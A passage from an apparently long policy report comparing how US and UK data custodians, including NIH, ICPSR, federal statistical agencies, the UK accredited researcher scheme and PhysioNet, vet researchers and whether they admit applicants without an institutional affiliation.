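The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* told families that nobody had released names, addresses or other identifying information. The investigators had decided not to tell families earlier for fear of causing distress and publicising the papers. Several families told McIntire they would never have taken part if they had known someone could use the data to promote racial division. Removing names had protected the children's identities, but not their families' interest in how researchers used the data.

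McIntire uncovered a second breach, in which an unidentified researcher in China obtained ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university. The affiliation rule failed to establish who the applicant was, which should be its simplest function. NIH says it has since made changes that will prevent this from happening again.

NIH has moved the ABCD data to a new platform with stricter security. Applicants must complete training, pass a test, belong to an accredited institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. The last condition might not have stopped Pesta's ABCD request, since NIH had not yet made any findings against him. To catch a similar case, NIH would also need to check for open investigations.

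### What CSU's involvement achieved

CSU's signature did not prevent the misuse, and the university was poorly placed to notice it. *Investigating the Roles and Responsibilities of Institutional Signing Officials* (Baek and Lawson, 2024) argues that once a researcher has the data, neither the access committee nor the researcher's institution is likely to notice uses that go beyond participants' consent. Only 12 of the 56 signing officials surveyed knew where data from federally funded projects go after the funding ends. That question was about data their own institutions produce, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they supervise borrowed data. The survey's response rate was also low, at 19%.

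CSU was more useful after the breach. It could interview Pesta, investigate his outside funding and dismiss him, and its dependence on NIH gave it a strong reason to do so. But it waited until NIH had reached its findings, almost two years after the first complaints, and dismissing Pesta did not recover the data. Neither NIH's ban nor the dismissal stopped Fuerst from publishing. Criminal penalties, which apply to some American social science data, could be imposed on someone in Fuerst's position without an employer's involvement.

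Supporters of the affiliation rule could point out that Fuerst, who refused to destroy the data, was not a university employee. This is a fair argument against giving copies to people whom nobody supervises. However, Fuerst got access under a rule that let Pesta vouch for him. If NIH had assessed each user individually, it could at least have checked Fuerst's background and made him sign his own agreement.

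An enclave would have dealt with the copies more directly. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes one at All of Us, an NIH programme collecting health and genetic data from at least a million people. Researchers must analyse the data on the programme's own cloud platform, which alerts staff if someone moves a large amount of data. The programme also carries out random audits. Controls like these would have made it much harder to put the Philadelphia data on a home computer or a Dutch server. They would not necessarily have stopped the paper, because Pesta could have run the same analysis inside the enclave. To stop it, somebody would also have had to compare the results with the purpose NIH had approved.

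### How often approved researchers break the rules

Official figures suggest that known violations are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 up to July 2018, or 0.1% of approved requests. About half the cases in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) began with mistakes by NIH or by the researchers who had supplied the data. In seven cases, users did research outside their approved request, and NIH suspended them for three or six months. In one of the seven, NIH also recommended that the signing official receive training in overseeing such projects.

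GAO covers the following six years and McIntire the whole period since 2007, but they do not count exactly the same things.

| Source | Period | Incidents | Approved requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2007 to July 2018 | 38 | 42,292 |
| GAO | July 2018 to May 2024 | 40, of which 36 involved restricted data | Not given |
| McIntire | Since 2007 | At least 63 | More than 92,000 |

Ten of GAO's 40 cases involved papers that did not cite an NIH database, which GAO does not consider a data management or security violation. Another seven involved research outside the approved request, seven were security breaches, and three involved access by unapproved users. NIH's access committees imposed penalties in eight cases, and nine were still under investigation in September 2024.

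The true rate of misuse is probably higher. NIH found these violations by reading researchers' progress reports, or because researchers or whistleblowers came forward. It did not routinely check whether users had encrypted their data or secured their servers, and GAO warned that it could be missing violations. Outsiders caught Pesta because he published a provocative paper. Kirkegaard had suggested in an email that getting data would be useful even if the group never published its analyses, because it could test its beliefs in private. NIH would have had little chance of detecting unpublished analyses.

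GAO now considers its recommendation on monitoring implemented, because NIH's September 2025 standards require repositories to keep logs, carry out audits and verify identities. These measures should make a faked affiliation harder to use and help NIH trace who downloaded a dataset. They will do less to show what someone does with a copy on a private computer.

Neither the two cases nor the official figures can show whether affiliated researchers are more trustworthy than unaffiliated ones, because NIH's rules exclude unaffiliated applicants and so there is no comparison group. A fair comparison would need a data holder that admits both groups, gives them similar data and checks them equally closely.

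## Restricted social science data in the United States

Custodians of American social science data hold users accountable in two main ways. University archives usually sign a contract with the researcher's institution. Federal statistical agencies can instead swear in the researcher, who may then go to prison for disclosing the data. Most of the agencies that publish eligibility rules still ask for an institutional affiliation, but a few do not.

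### ICPSR's contract with the institution

The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), based at the University of Michigan, is the largest social science archive in the United States. Much of its collection is open to anyone. For public data funded by grants or contracts, ICPSR (2025) requires only a login and acceptance of its terms, and people outside its member institutions can pay a fee for other public data. For restricted data, the user's institution must sign a legal agreement. According to ICPSR's help page *I am not affiliated with an academic or research institution*, self-employed people and others with no affiliation in most cases cannot get restricted data. Journalists, government employees and some others may be able to, and ICPSR asks them to write to it describing their circumstances.

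The investigator and the institution's signing official both sign ICPSR's *Restricted Data Use Agreement for Restricted Data in the Virtual Data Enclave*. This version covers data from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency that funds development projects in poor countries. The institution declares that it has a record of handling sensitive data properly and accepts liability for its researchers' actions as far as the law permits. It must investigate alleged violations under its own misconduct rules. It also agrees to cover the University of Michigan's losses from its researchers' use of the data, except where Michigan was negligent. NIH's agreement contains no such indemnity, so an institution's ability to pay matters more to ICPSR than to NIH.

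Many kinds of organisation can sign, including companies, housing authorities, tribal organisations and faith-based groups. An independent researcher could in principle set up a company and apply through it. But a new company would struggle to show a record of using sensitive data, and the researcher would still need an ethics board to approve or exempt the project.

As with dbGaP, access ends when the investigator leaves the institution. ICPSR then keeps their saved work for three months and deletes the account if no new institution has signed by then.

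These terms are demanding for data that never leave ICPSR's virtual enclave. The enclave blocks downloads, but it cannot stop someone from photographing the screen, even though the agreement forbids it. ICPSR could respond by cutting off access, telling the institution's funders or going to court, but a contract cannot make a violation a crime. These limits are probably one reason ICPSR still wants an institution to back each user. A company sharing records of AI tests would face the same limits.

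### Sponsors and small organisations

People who work at an institution but lack a doctorate or a senior post can apply through a sponsor. ICPSR's *I want to apply for access to restricted use data* describes the procedure for CFData, an archive on ICPSR's site. A researcher eligible to lead projects takes responsibility for the agreement and lists the junior person as research staff. CFData also considers some people case by case, including analysts at foundations and small consulting firms.

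An independent researcher might also occasionally get access through a sponsor. ICPSR's enclave agreement defines research staff as people at the investigator's institution, including agents for whom the institution accepts responsibility. A university could perhaps make the researcher its agent, but it would then be liable for their mistakes.

SOMAR, ICPSR's social media archive, has stricter written rules. Its holdings include data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The lead researcher must belong to an academic institution or to a nonprofit that focuses on scientific or public interest research. They must also provide an institutional email address and proof of current affiliation. SOMAR does not accept LinkedIn profiles or personal websites as proof. For data in the enclave, they also need a signing official's signature and a doctorate or another terminal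 degree, such as a law degree.

SOMAR's form offers "Independent researcher" as a role, but the question is about the applicant's role at their institution, so this option does not seem to help applicants without one. SOMAR also requires every collaborator who handles data to apply separately. Under that rule, Fuerst could not have worked on the data as Pesta's assistant without applying too.

### Databrary and the education licences

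Databrary, a library of research video, lets institutions choose its users. According to Databrary's *Institutions*, only academic, research, government or health organisations can authorise researchers, and each must use an ethics board that meets US-equivalent standards. These organisations typically authorise people who do independent research and can lead funding applications. Those researchers' staff and students may then get supervised access as affiliates. Databrary therefore does not have to assess individuals, but unaffiliated researchers cannot make their case to it directly.

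The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, also had a licence application system for organisations that wanted restricted data, according to *Restricted Use Data Licenses*, a 2012 page from its parent, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES).

NCES is now closed to all new applicants. Public Citizen's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit by education researchers, challenged the department's decisions to stop processing applications and end remote access. The department later kept remote access for existing users, but by then it had accepted no new applications for four months, according to a statement published by Public Citizen. The halt was still in place in June 2026, when NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) reported that NCES had also paused its review of applications already submitted.

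### Special Sworn Status

Title 13 of the US Code allows only sworn officers and employees to examine individual census records. The Census Bureau therefore binds outside researchers personally, making them a kind of temporary staff with Special Sworn Status. On the bureau's form, researchers offer their services without pay and waive any claim to compensation.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), researchers seeking Special Sworn Status give fingerprints, undergo a background investigation and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. They also take four training courses every year. They then work at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure Census Bureau facility at a partner institution, although some projects allow remote access.

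The penalty for unlawful disclosure is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, according to the Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure*. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2022) sets the same maximum for people who work with confidential data as sworn agents of other statistical agencies. These penalties apply to individuals, even after they change jobs.

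The Title 44 offence covers less than a typical data use agreement prohibits. It applies to people who wilfully disclose information to someone not entitled to it, knowing that the law forbids this. If Pesta's data had come under this law, passing them to an unapproved person could have been a crime, but using them to study a topic he had left out of his application would not have been a crime under this provision.

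The application process and the enclave offer some protection against that kind of misuse. Applicants must describe the results they expect to take out of the enclave, and agency staff check the actual results before release. The staff mainly look for anything that could identify a person or business, but they can also compare the results with the project description.

### Can an unaffiliated person apply?

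Researchers request confidential data from 16 federal statistical agencies and units through the Standard Application Process. Garnier (2026) explains in *One Front Door, Years in the Making* that Congress required a common process in 2018 because researchers had faced different forms and rules at nearly every agency. The application portal covers about 1,400 confidential datasets, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Data Availability in Academic Research* (2024).

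The 2018 law allows for people without employers. It opens the process to "researchers, and other individuals, as appropriate", and its definition of an agent includes a self-employed researcher who has an agreement with an agency and works under its control. But agencies have their own eligibility rules, which NSF lists.

| Agency | Affiliation required | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US educational institution, US government research arm or nonprofit | Lived in the US for three of the last five years |
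| Bureau of Justice Statistics | Educational institution, government research arm or nonprofit | Evidence of meeting human subjects rules |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics; NCES; National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | US educational institution or nonprofit | None listed |
| Energy Information Administration; IRS Statistics of Income | US educational institution or nonprofit | US citizenship |
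| National Agricultural Statistics Service | None listed, but the institution must sign a memorandum accepting responsibility | Research takes place in the US; graduate students cannot lead |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis; Economic Research Service | None listed | US citizenship |
| Federal Reserve Board | None listed | US citizenship; lived in the US for three of the last five years |

An unaffiliated person therefore cannot get Census Bureau data, even by taking the oath and passing the background check. The bureau may have little choice, because the Title 13 provision on temporary staff, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, mentions employees of government bodies and private organisations but not self-employed people. It is less clear why the Bureau of Labor Statistics requires an affiliation. It presumably has a legal reason, since agencies may add their own criteria only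 where law or regulation requires them, but the 2018 law's definition of an agent does not provide one.

The Economic Research Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, looks like the most practical option for an independent researcher with US citizenship. Researchers can access its data from their own computers through a remote enclave. The Federal Reserve Board provides access only at its Washington headquarters, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis requires a security clearance for access from home.

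Even the agencies without a written affiliation rule might turn an independent researcher away. The common form requires applicants to enter an employer or other affiliation, and the checks on applicants include their job title and organisation. The lack of a written rule does not show that any of these agencies has ever approved someone without an institution.

A small nonprofit can meet these requirements much more easily than NIH's. Agencies that require an affiliation generally accept a nonprofit, and their published rules set no minimum size and do not require a permanent senior post. Their lists of eligible institutions do not include companies. An analyst at a two-person charity could therefore qualify for Census Bureau data, while a senior scientist at a large company apparently could not. This is a poor test of competence or security, although it may reflect a preference for research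 with a public purpose.

### What is left for the employer to do

Once a researcher has sworn the oath and started work in an enclave, the government is already doing most of what an employer usually would. It has investigated the person, controls the computers and the results, and can prosecute. Agencies also judge for themselves whether applicants have the skills for the project. An employer can still discipline staff for carelessness that is not a crime and arrange ethical review. These are useful, but they seem a weak reason to exclude someone who has passed every other check. The Federal Reserve Board's rules suggest that an agency can manage without a formal affiliation requirement.

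Money is often the bigger obstacle. According to *Data Access Fees*, from the University of Pennsylvania's research data centre (PFSRDC), centres customarily charge outsiders $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year. The university's own researchers pay nothing. Agencies may charge too. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* lists a minimum of $3,000 per project for data from the National Center for Health Statistics, plus a possible $1,800 for the Special Sworn Status application. At these rates, a two-year project using health data would cost an outsider about $35,000 to $45,000. The researcher could avoid the annual fee by using one of the health agency's own centres in Maryland or Atlanta, but would have to travel there or live nearby.

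An institution can lower these costs by joining the network. The cheapest way is to join a consortium that shares a centre's running costs, and some consortia waive user fees for their members' researchers, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Access at Your Institution*. Only academic and nonprofit research institutions can join, and they must ask the centre about terms. In December 2024 the network was not accepting applications for new centres and had no date for resuming.

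The host institution has some practical influence over applications. Applicants for Census Bureau data must submit a form confirming that a centre knows about the project. They must also show how the research would benefit the bureau. Many find this difficult, and NSF recommends getting help from the centre's administrator. A researcher at a member university may have that administrator on campus.

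Remote access can spare researchers the travel and sometimes the fee. In January 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics charged an annual fee for access at a research data centre but nothing for access through its own virtual enclave. The enclave offers only two datasets, one from a long-running survey of young people's working lives and one on fatal injuries at work. Users still need an institutional affiliation.

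## Britain's accredited researcher scheme

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets British public authorities share de-identified data with researchers who hold individual accreditation. The statutory criteria for researchers cover qualifications, training and a signed declaration, but not employment. Some of the organisations that run the enclaves still ask researchers to have an employer, so an unaffiliated researcher's chances of access depend largely on which enclave holds the data.

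### Person, project and enclave

The researcher, the project and the enclave each need accreditation from the UK Statistics Authority, the public body that oversees official statistics. Parliament approved the criteria in July 2018, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. The scheme covers almost any data that public authorities hold, except data from health services or adult social care. The public authority that owns the data can still refuse an accredited researcher's request.

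To start a project, the researcher applies through the enclave where they plan to work. Its staff check the application against the criteria, and the data owner normally has to agree. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits straightforward projects itself and refers others to its Research Accreditation Panel. Under its terms of reference (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel*, 2026), the panel considers a project's public benefit, analytical merit, feasibility, privacy risks and ethical review. The Authority names the panel's members and publishes its minutes, so outsiders can see much more of its work than of a typical genomic committee's. Refused applicants can appeal only if the panel departed from its own procedures or there was another serious irregularity.

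In Britain, the enclave's operator has to show that it has the security controls required by ISO 27001, and this covers everyone who uses the enclave. Under dbGaP, each user's institution has to meet a security standard itself. A small nonprofit using a British enclave therefore avoids what would probably be its largest cost under dbGaP.

### Who qualifies

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's national statistical agency, handles applications from researchers. For full accreditation, ONS requires them to:

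- have a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, at grade 2:2 (a lower second) or above, or at least three years of quantitative research experience
- complete Safe Researcher Training and pass a test
- accept a declaration that commits them to protecting the confidentiality of the data
- appear on a public register, unless they give the UK Statistics Authority a good reason to leave them off

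Accreditation lasts five years. To renew it, the researcher has their qualifications or experience checked again and retakes the test.

These requirements are modest. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2019) suggested that research methods and analysis should make up about half of the degree, and listed psychology, geography and political science among suitable subjects. Experience could come from several jobs or from academic study, as long as the applicant named the statistical techniques they had used. Applicants do not need publications or a senior post, so a recent graduate can qualify, which is not the case at dbGaP. ONS offers the training free, and the whole process takes around three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Researcher approvals and accreditation*.

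The training covers data security, personal responsibility and how to avoid revealing anyone's identity in published results. It can prevent careless mistakes, but passing the test doesn't show that someone is honest, and Pesta would probably have passed. However, everyone on a project needs accreditation, so Fuerst would have had to qualify and sign the declaration himself.

The UK Statistics Authority can withdraw accreditation after taking advice from the panel. It set out ten grounds for withdrawing or suspending a researcher's accreditation in the revised criteria it proposed in the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). They include:

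- dishonesty in the application, or failure to disclose something important
- breaking a data access agreement or data protection law
- a relevant criminal conviction
- failing the required training
- letting someone without accreditation reach identifiable data, even through negligence
- bringing the scheme into disrepute

Most of these are specific enough for a researcher to know what to avoid. The exception is disrepute, which the Authority could in principle use against someone whose findings caused offence. Under the draft, the Authority could also tell the enclaves which researchers' accreditation it had removed. P3G proposed a similar sanction for geneticists in 2009.

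The Act also makes it a crime to disclose personal information in breach of its rules on research data. As with Special Sworn Status in the United States, researchers can be prosecuted whether or not they have an employer. For lesser misconduct, an unaffiliated researcher could lose access but would have no employer to discipline them.

### Applying without an employer

In 2019 a self-employed person could apply, because the Authority's guidance provided for people without an employer. Anyone applying "in a private capacity" was to write "none" in the box for their organisation, and ONS would use their personal contact details.

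It is less clear whether private applicants can still be accredited. Applicants now need an account on the Hub, ONS's online system for managing accreditation, and must give an organisation's name and email address to open one. The instructions do not mention private applicants. A freelancer with a registered business might be able to use its name and email domain, or ONS might make an exception for someone who asks. An organisation's email address is a convenient way to check identity, but nothing else in the accreditation process seems to depend on it, because ONS checks qualifications separately.

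People who do not yet meet the criteria can apply for provisional accreditation, which lasts three years. A fully accredited researcher must oversee all the applicant's projects and accept responsibility if the applicant breaks the declaration. The employer matters much more here, because ONS requires the two to work for the same organisation. Someone working alone has no such colleague, and the rule prevents an accredited researcher at a university from supervising them, even if willing. The Authority's 2026 draft of the criteria asks only for a fully accredited researcher who agrees to direct, supervise and take responsibility for the work. ONS could therefore drop the same-organisation rule without contradicting the draft, although the supervisor would then have less day-to-day contact with the applicant and no authority as their manager.

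It is unclear whether ONS has ever accredited a self-employed person, because the forms show who could apply but not who succeeded. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* page has a list of accredited researchers, correct as of 7 July 2026. The list might answer the question if it records employers, although a consultant could appear under a client's name. Tricia Dodd, an independent member of the accreditation panel, is a freelance statistical consultant who previously held senior posts at ONS, but her place on the panel does not show how ONS treats freelance applicants.

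### Safe Rooms, SafePods and working from home

ONS's own enclave is the Secure Research Service. It had 142 datasets available for researchers to request, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, a report from a partnership that helps fund the service. Researchers with an accredited project can use it from several places, and ONS makes two of them available to every accredited researcher, whatever arrangements their organisation has:

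- Safe Rooms are bookable rooms with secure terminals at ONS offices in Titchfield, Hampshire, and Newport, South Wales. They are open from 9am to 4pm on weekdays.
- SafePods are small, self-contained secure rooms around the UK, mainly at universities and research institutions. A related facility at the London School of Economics has desks for one or more people.

A researcher can work from an ordinary office or from home only if their employer has an Assured Organisational Connectivity agreement. ONS first checks the organisation's physical security, governance and technical systems. Researchers must then use approved devices that belong to the organisation. At home, they must also use its secure network and work only from an address they have registered with ONS.

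Data owners can restrict access further. ONS gives each project one of three access levels: Safe Rooms and SafePods only, those plus an approved office, or all of these plus home. A project's most restricted dataset sets the level for the whole project. If one dataset is available only in a Safe Room or SafePod, a professor at a well-equipped university has to travel there just as a freelancer would. With less sensitive data, the professor can work from home while the freelancer still has to travel.

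This seems a reasonable use of affiliation. When someone connects from an office, the organisation's computers and building become part of the security system, so ONS has to be able to trust them. People whose organisations have no agreement can still get access, but by a less convenient route. The inconvenience can be serious for independent researchers. Many do their research around a paid job and would find it hard to use a Safe Room that closes at 4pm on weekdays. Those who live far from a SafePod would lose a lot of time travelling, especially on projects that involve many short sessions.

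Outsiders now have fewer alternatives within ONS. Its newer Integrated Data Service decided to concentrate on ONS's own statistics and stop accepting unsolicited outside applications for new projects, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025). That December, ONS proposed ending exploratory projects in the Secure Research Service, according to the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025). These projects let researchers test whether a full project is feasible, though few people had asked for them and their results cannot be published. Losing them would probably matter most to newcomers without earlier work to draw on. The panel suggested that ONS could provide simple summary tables instead, so researchers could at least check whether a dataset contained enough people for their study.

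### SecureLab's extra signature

The UK Data Service, whose legal entity is the University of Essex, runs another enclave called SecureLab. It holds detailed versions of major ONS surveys, including the Labour Force Survey and the Crime Survey for England and Wales. The service is accredited under the Digital Economy Act until 31 March 2030, subject to annual reviews (UK Data Service, 2025). Researchers who want ONS data need the same individual accreditation as at the Secure Research Service.

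With a few exceptions, SecureLab applicants must also be in the UK and belong to a UK organisation that "would take legal responsibility for their data access", according to the UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data*. The researcher and their organisation sign a contract with the University of Essex, which does not accept edited versions. The person who countersigns must have the authority to accept legal responsibility for the whole organisation. Researchers who change organisations need a new agreement.

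The same contract applies to SecureLab's data from other sources, such as the Millennium Cohort Study and Understanding Society, a large survey that follows British households over time. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access non-ONS controlled data* does not list an affiliation among its requirements for researchers. But every user needs an organisation's countersignature before entering SecureLab, so an unaffiliated researcher would meet the same obstacle later.

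The countersignature is hard to justify as a security measure. The service has a reason to want an institution's agreement when researchers connect from a device there. But researchers also need the signature to use a SafePod or the Safe Room at Essex, which don't involve their employer's computers. The employer doesn't have to supply the ethics check either, because the UK Data Service sends applications for ONS data to the UK Statistics Authority for that. The organisation is left with accepting liability and disciplining the researcher, which may matter more to a university, which could worry about legal costs, than to a national statistical agency.

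The Digital Economy Act does not seem to require this arrangement, since ONS's access rules for the Secure Research Service contain no equivalent condition. An accredited researcher without an affiliation could therefore avoid the countersignature by applying to ONS instead, if ONS holds the same dataset in its own enclave and the data owner agrees.

A small nonprofit would have a much easier time with SecureLab than with dbGaP. The rules set no minimum size for the organisation and do not limit applications to universities. A charity's director could sign for an analyst, who could then work in a SafePod, so the charity would not need to build anything. The UK Data Service estimates that a well-prepared application takes three to four months if the data owners ask for no changes. As at ICPSR, a freelancer might try to apply through their own company, but the rules do not address this and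 the University of Essex might refuse.

### Scotland's approved organisations

Scotland has a stricter affiliation rule for direct access to its secure public sector data. Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers get access, says they must work for or be affiliated with an approved organisation throughout the project. Only UK public sector bodies can currently be approved: selected universities, the National Health Service, local authorities and the Scottish Government. Charities and companies are excluded, so their staff cannot work with the data directly, however well qualified they are.

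Since 30 October 2025, applicants to Scotland's Researcher Access Service have also needed accreditation from ONS. In *Accredited researcher status introduced for Research Access Service applications*, Research Data Scotland presents this as part of a move to align with the Digital Economy Act. The change should reduce the differences between Scottish and other British procedures. It does not help people outside the approved organisations, because Scotland still requires affiliation as well as individual accreditation.

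Other researchers can either find a partner at an approved institution or ask eDRIS, Scotland's electronic Data Research and Innovation Service, to carry out the analysis for them. Neither option requires them to have an institution of their own, but Research Data Scotland describes both as being for researchers from other organisations and does not mention people who have no affiliation.

Having someone else run the analysis can work well for a precise question, such as how often people with one condition later develop another. The researcher writes the plan and receives the results without seeing any individual's record. This arrangement works less well when the researcher needs to look through the data to decide what to ask, because each new idea means another request. The person running the analysis also has to understand the method well enough to notice errors. A holder of AI test records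 could offer the same service, with similar limits. Researchers could easily delegate counting how often a model refused a certain kind of request, but it would be harder to delegate reading transcripts for signs of unexpected behaviour.

### How many researchers use the scheme

The scheme had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 enclaves and nearly 1,300 projects by July 2026, according to the UK Statistics Authority. Far fewer researchers are active at any one time. ADR UK's report counted about 1,900 in the Secure Research Service, working on about 800 projects. An older ONS bulletin, *The future of the Secure Research Service*, gave about 1,500 researchers. In July 2026 ONS counted 868 current projects in the service, including 254 that had started in the previous 12 months.

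These numbers weaken the argument that data holders cannot realistically check individuals. One national body has checked the qualifications of thousands of people, and every enclave in the scheme can rely on the result. A small archive would lack the resources to do this alone, but it could recognise another body's accreditation, as Scotland does. Most accredited researchers presumably have employers, though, and verifying someone with no organisation may take more work.

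ONS has a policy for investigating breaches in the Secure Research Service, but there seem to be no public figures on how many breaches have occurred or how many people have lost their accreditation. In September 2025 the accreditation panel supported a new procedure for enclaves to report incidents and major changes to the UK Statistics Authority, starting that December. Members suggested extending it to individual researchers, and the panel's secretariat agreed to consider this.

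Without those figures, nobody can say whether the British scheme controls misuse better than dbGaP does. Comparing researchers with and without employers would be even harder, because the number without employers is unknown and may be very small. If the Authority published breaches by type of affiliation, those figures could be some of the best available evidence on whether having an employer affects misuse once a researcher is working inside an enclave.

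### The 2026 consultation

The UK Statistics Authority began reviewing the criteria in 2025. It hoped to publish new ones by spring 2026, according to its *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025), but the formal consultation did not open until 31 July 2026 and was due to close on 23 October. The main proposals for researchers would make it easier to qualify.

| | Criteria in force | Proposed criteria |
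|---|---|---|
| Degree | Substantial mathematics or statistics | Relevant analytical or research methods training, such as quantitative, statistical or mixed methods |
| Alternative to a degree | Three years of quantitative research | Two years of applied research |
| Training | Safe Researcher Training and a test | Training in safe data handling and disclosure control, with more possible during the accreditation period |
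| Length of accreditation | Five years | Five years |

The wider definition of experience would help people who learned research outside a university. A software engineer who had spent two years testing AI systems might qualify, even if little of the work had been statistical. The main risk seems to be poor research, because some of these people might lack the skills to analyse complicated survey data properly. The weaker rule seems unlikely to do much harm to privacy, since projects must still show analytical merit and results are still checked before they leave the enclave.

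No outcome seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the consultation has ended. In mid-November, the Royal Statistical Society's list *Upcoming policy consultations* still showed it as open, with a closing date of 31 December 2027, which could be an extension or a mistake. The Authority's board has to approve any new criteria, and the accreditation panel is due to meet on 15 December.

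The draft still doesn't require researchers to have an employer. It provides for checks on applicants' identities, which could reduce the need for an organisation's email address. However, it would not expressly stop an enclave or data owner from adding its own affiliation rule. Under the draft, an enclave could lose its accreditation if it has "unreasonably refused" to provide its services. An accredited researcher turned away for lacking an employer might try to rely on this, but the draft does not define an unreasonable refusal, and a university could argue that it is reasonable to want someone to share the legal risk.

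## PhysioNet and registered access: checking the person instead of the employer

A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs PhysioNet, a repository that releases hospital records to individual researchers. PhysioNet's staff check who the applicant is and why they want the data, and the applicant then signs the data use agreement without a signing official. An affiliation still makes an application easier, as it does under registered access, the GA4GH proposal for admitting researchers without reviewing each project.

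### From account to download

PhysioNet opened in 1999 and receives funding from NIH. Anyone can download most of its data, but Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*, counted more than 150 databases in June 2025 that require "credentialed access", which means that staff must first approve the user. They include MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records. To get MIMIC, a researcher has to:

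1. Create an account and apply for approval. The form asks for an affiliation and a description of the research. MIT's *Problem Set 0* (2025), an assignment for a machine learning class, tells students to write at least 20 words.
2. Wait for staff to check their identity and confirm that they have a "legitimate interest in the data", as PhysioNet puts it.
3. Complete a course on research with human subjects, which takes several hours, and upload the report.
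4. Sign a separate agreement for each dataset they want. The MIMIC collection has six.

Students and postdocs must name their supervisor as a reference. According to MIMIC's instructions, other applicants also need one, such as a colleague, if they do not appear on their organisation's website. PhysioNet emails the reference and waits for a reply. A postdoc can therefore get the data in their own name, whereas at dbGaP their supervisor would have to request it and oversee the project.

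PhysioNet's licence has only two parties, the user and the MIT laboratory. The user promises not to identify any person or institution in the records, not to share access with anyone, to take reasonable care to keep the data secure, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. Users who publish results must make their code available. The licence does not end access when a user changes jobs. Colleagues and students cannot work from the same copy, because each person needs their own approval.

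### Applicants without an employer

PhysioNet's instructions do not explain how it treats independent researchers. According to MIMIC's access guide, applicants should provide an institutional affiliation, though an institutional email address is "not required, but helpful". Their reference should also be able to verify the affiliation, which would be awkward for an applicant who has none.

The best evidence that PhysioNet accepts applications from independent researchers is a form used by APTOS, an ophthalmology society in the Asia-Pacific region. Its *Application for Credentialed Access* tells independent researchers to put "None" as their affiliation. APTOS grants access to each applicant as an individual, under an agreement that matches PhysioNet's almost word for word. PhysioNet lets anyone reuse its software, so APTOS may have copied the instruction along with the agreement. If so,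 PhysioNet's form has the same instruction. That is an inference, and it doesn't show how often either organisation approves independent applicants.

An independent researcher would have to establish their background in some other way. According to ORCID (2022), a nonprofit that gives researchers permanent ID numbers, PhysioNet's staff look at what a researcher's ORCID record contains and who added each item, since a publication added by the publisher is more reliable than one the researcher typed in. This helps independent researchers who have already published, but a newcomer with no papers and no employer would depend heavily on their reference.

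### The "MIT Affiliates" course

The training step has caused unnecessary confusion. PhysioNet recommends a course from the CITI Program, an American provider of research training. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* tells people with no connection to MIT to register under "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Affiliates", which makes the course free. People who register as independent learners have to pay. An independent researcher could easily choose that option because the term seems to describe them.

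Choosing the first option can also look like making a false claim. In 2026, one approved user who had recently graduated from another university hesitated because the form asked them to affirm a formal tie to MIT, such as employment or enrolment. PhysioNet now explains in its FAQ that the option is meant for outsiders.

Some people have got stuck here after completing other steps. In the forum post *Data Access Issues faced*, a student from India wrote that CITI did not list their institution and that they could not afford to pay as an independent learner. *Need Access to RadGraph2 Dataset from PhysioNet* is a post by someone who had already passed the identity check but could not afford the course either, and whose several emails to PhysioNet and CITI had gone unanswered. Both people could probably have taken the course free through the MIT option. PhysioNet could fix most of this by giving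 the option a clearer name. In Britain, ONS avoids the problem by offering its accredited researcher training free.

### Waiting times and users

PhysioNet normally takes one to two weeks to approve an applicant, but it has had repeated backlogs. In December 2020, it stopped accepting new applications for more than two weeks so that staff could catch up (PhysioNet, 2020). PhysioNet (2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days. SabariNathan (2023), who applied in order to enter a chest X-ray competition, quoted a message that gave a target of four weeks. In June 2026, staffing changes in the research group caused more "significant delays", according to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026).

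These delays partly reflect how many people apply. Staff were reviewing about 350 applications a week in 2022, according to ORCID, or roughly 18,000 a year. dbGaP has approved an average of about 5,000 requests a year since 2007. The figures aren't directly comparable, because PhysioNet approves people while dbGaP approves projects, and some of PhysioNet's applicants presumably fail. Even so, one university laboratory has managed to check individuals in large numbers, although losing a few staff can delay every applicant.

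PhysioNet has more than 250,000 registered users from over 180 countries, but many of them may use only its open data. It does not appear to publish the number of credentialed users or violations, so outsiders cannot calculate how often credentialed users misuse the data.

PhysioNet's clearest public warning about misuse, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), reminds users that the agreement prohibits sharing data with third parties, including online AI services. It strongly recommends running models locally. Users who choose an online service must make sure that the company does not keep the data, train on it or let its staff read it. PhysioNet admits that it cannot verify what these companies do, so users have to judge for themselves. A university may have lawyers to check a company's terms, but a researcher working alone usually has to interpret them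 without that help.

### Registered access and its missing third category

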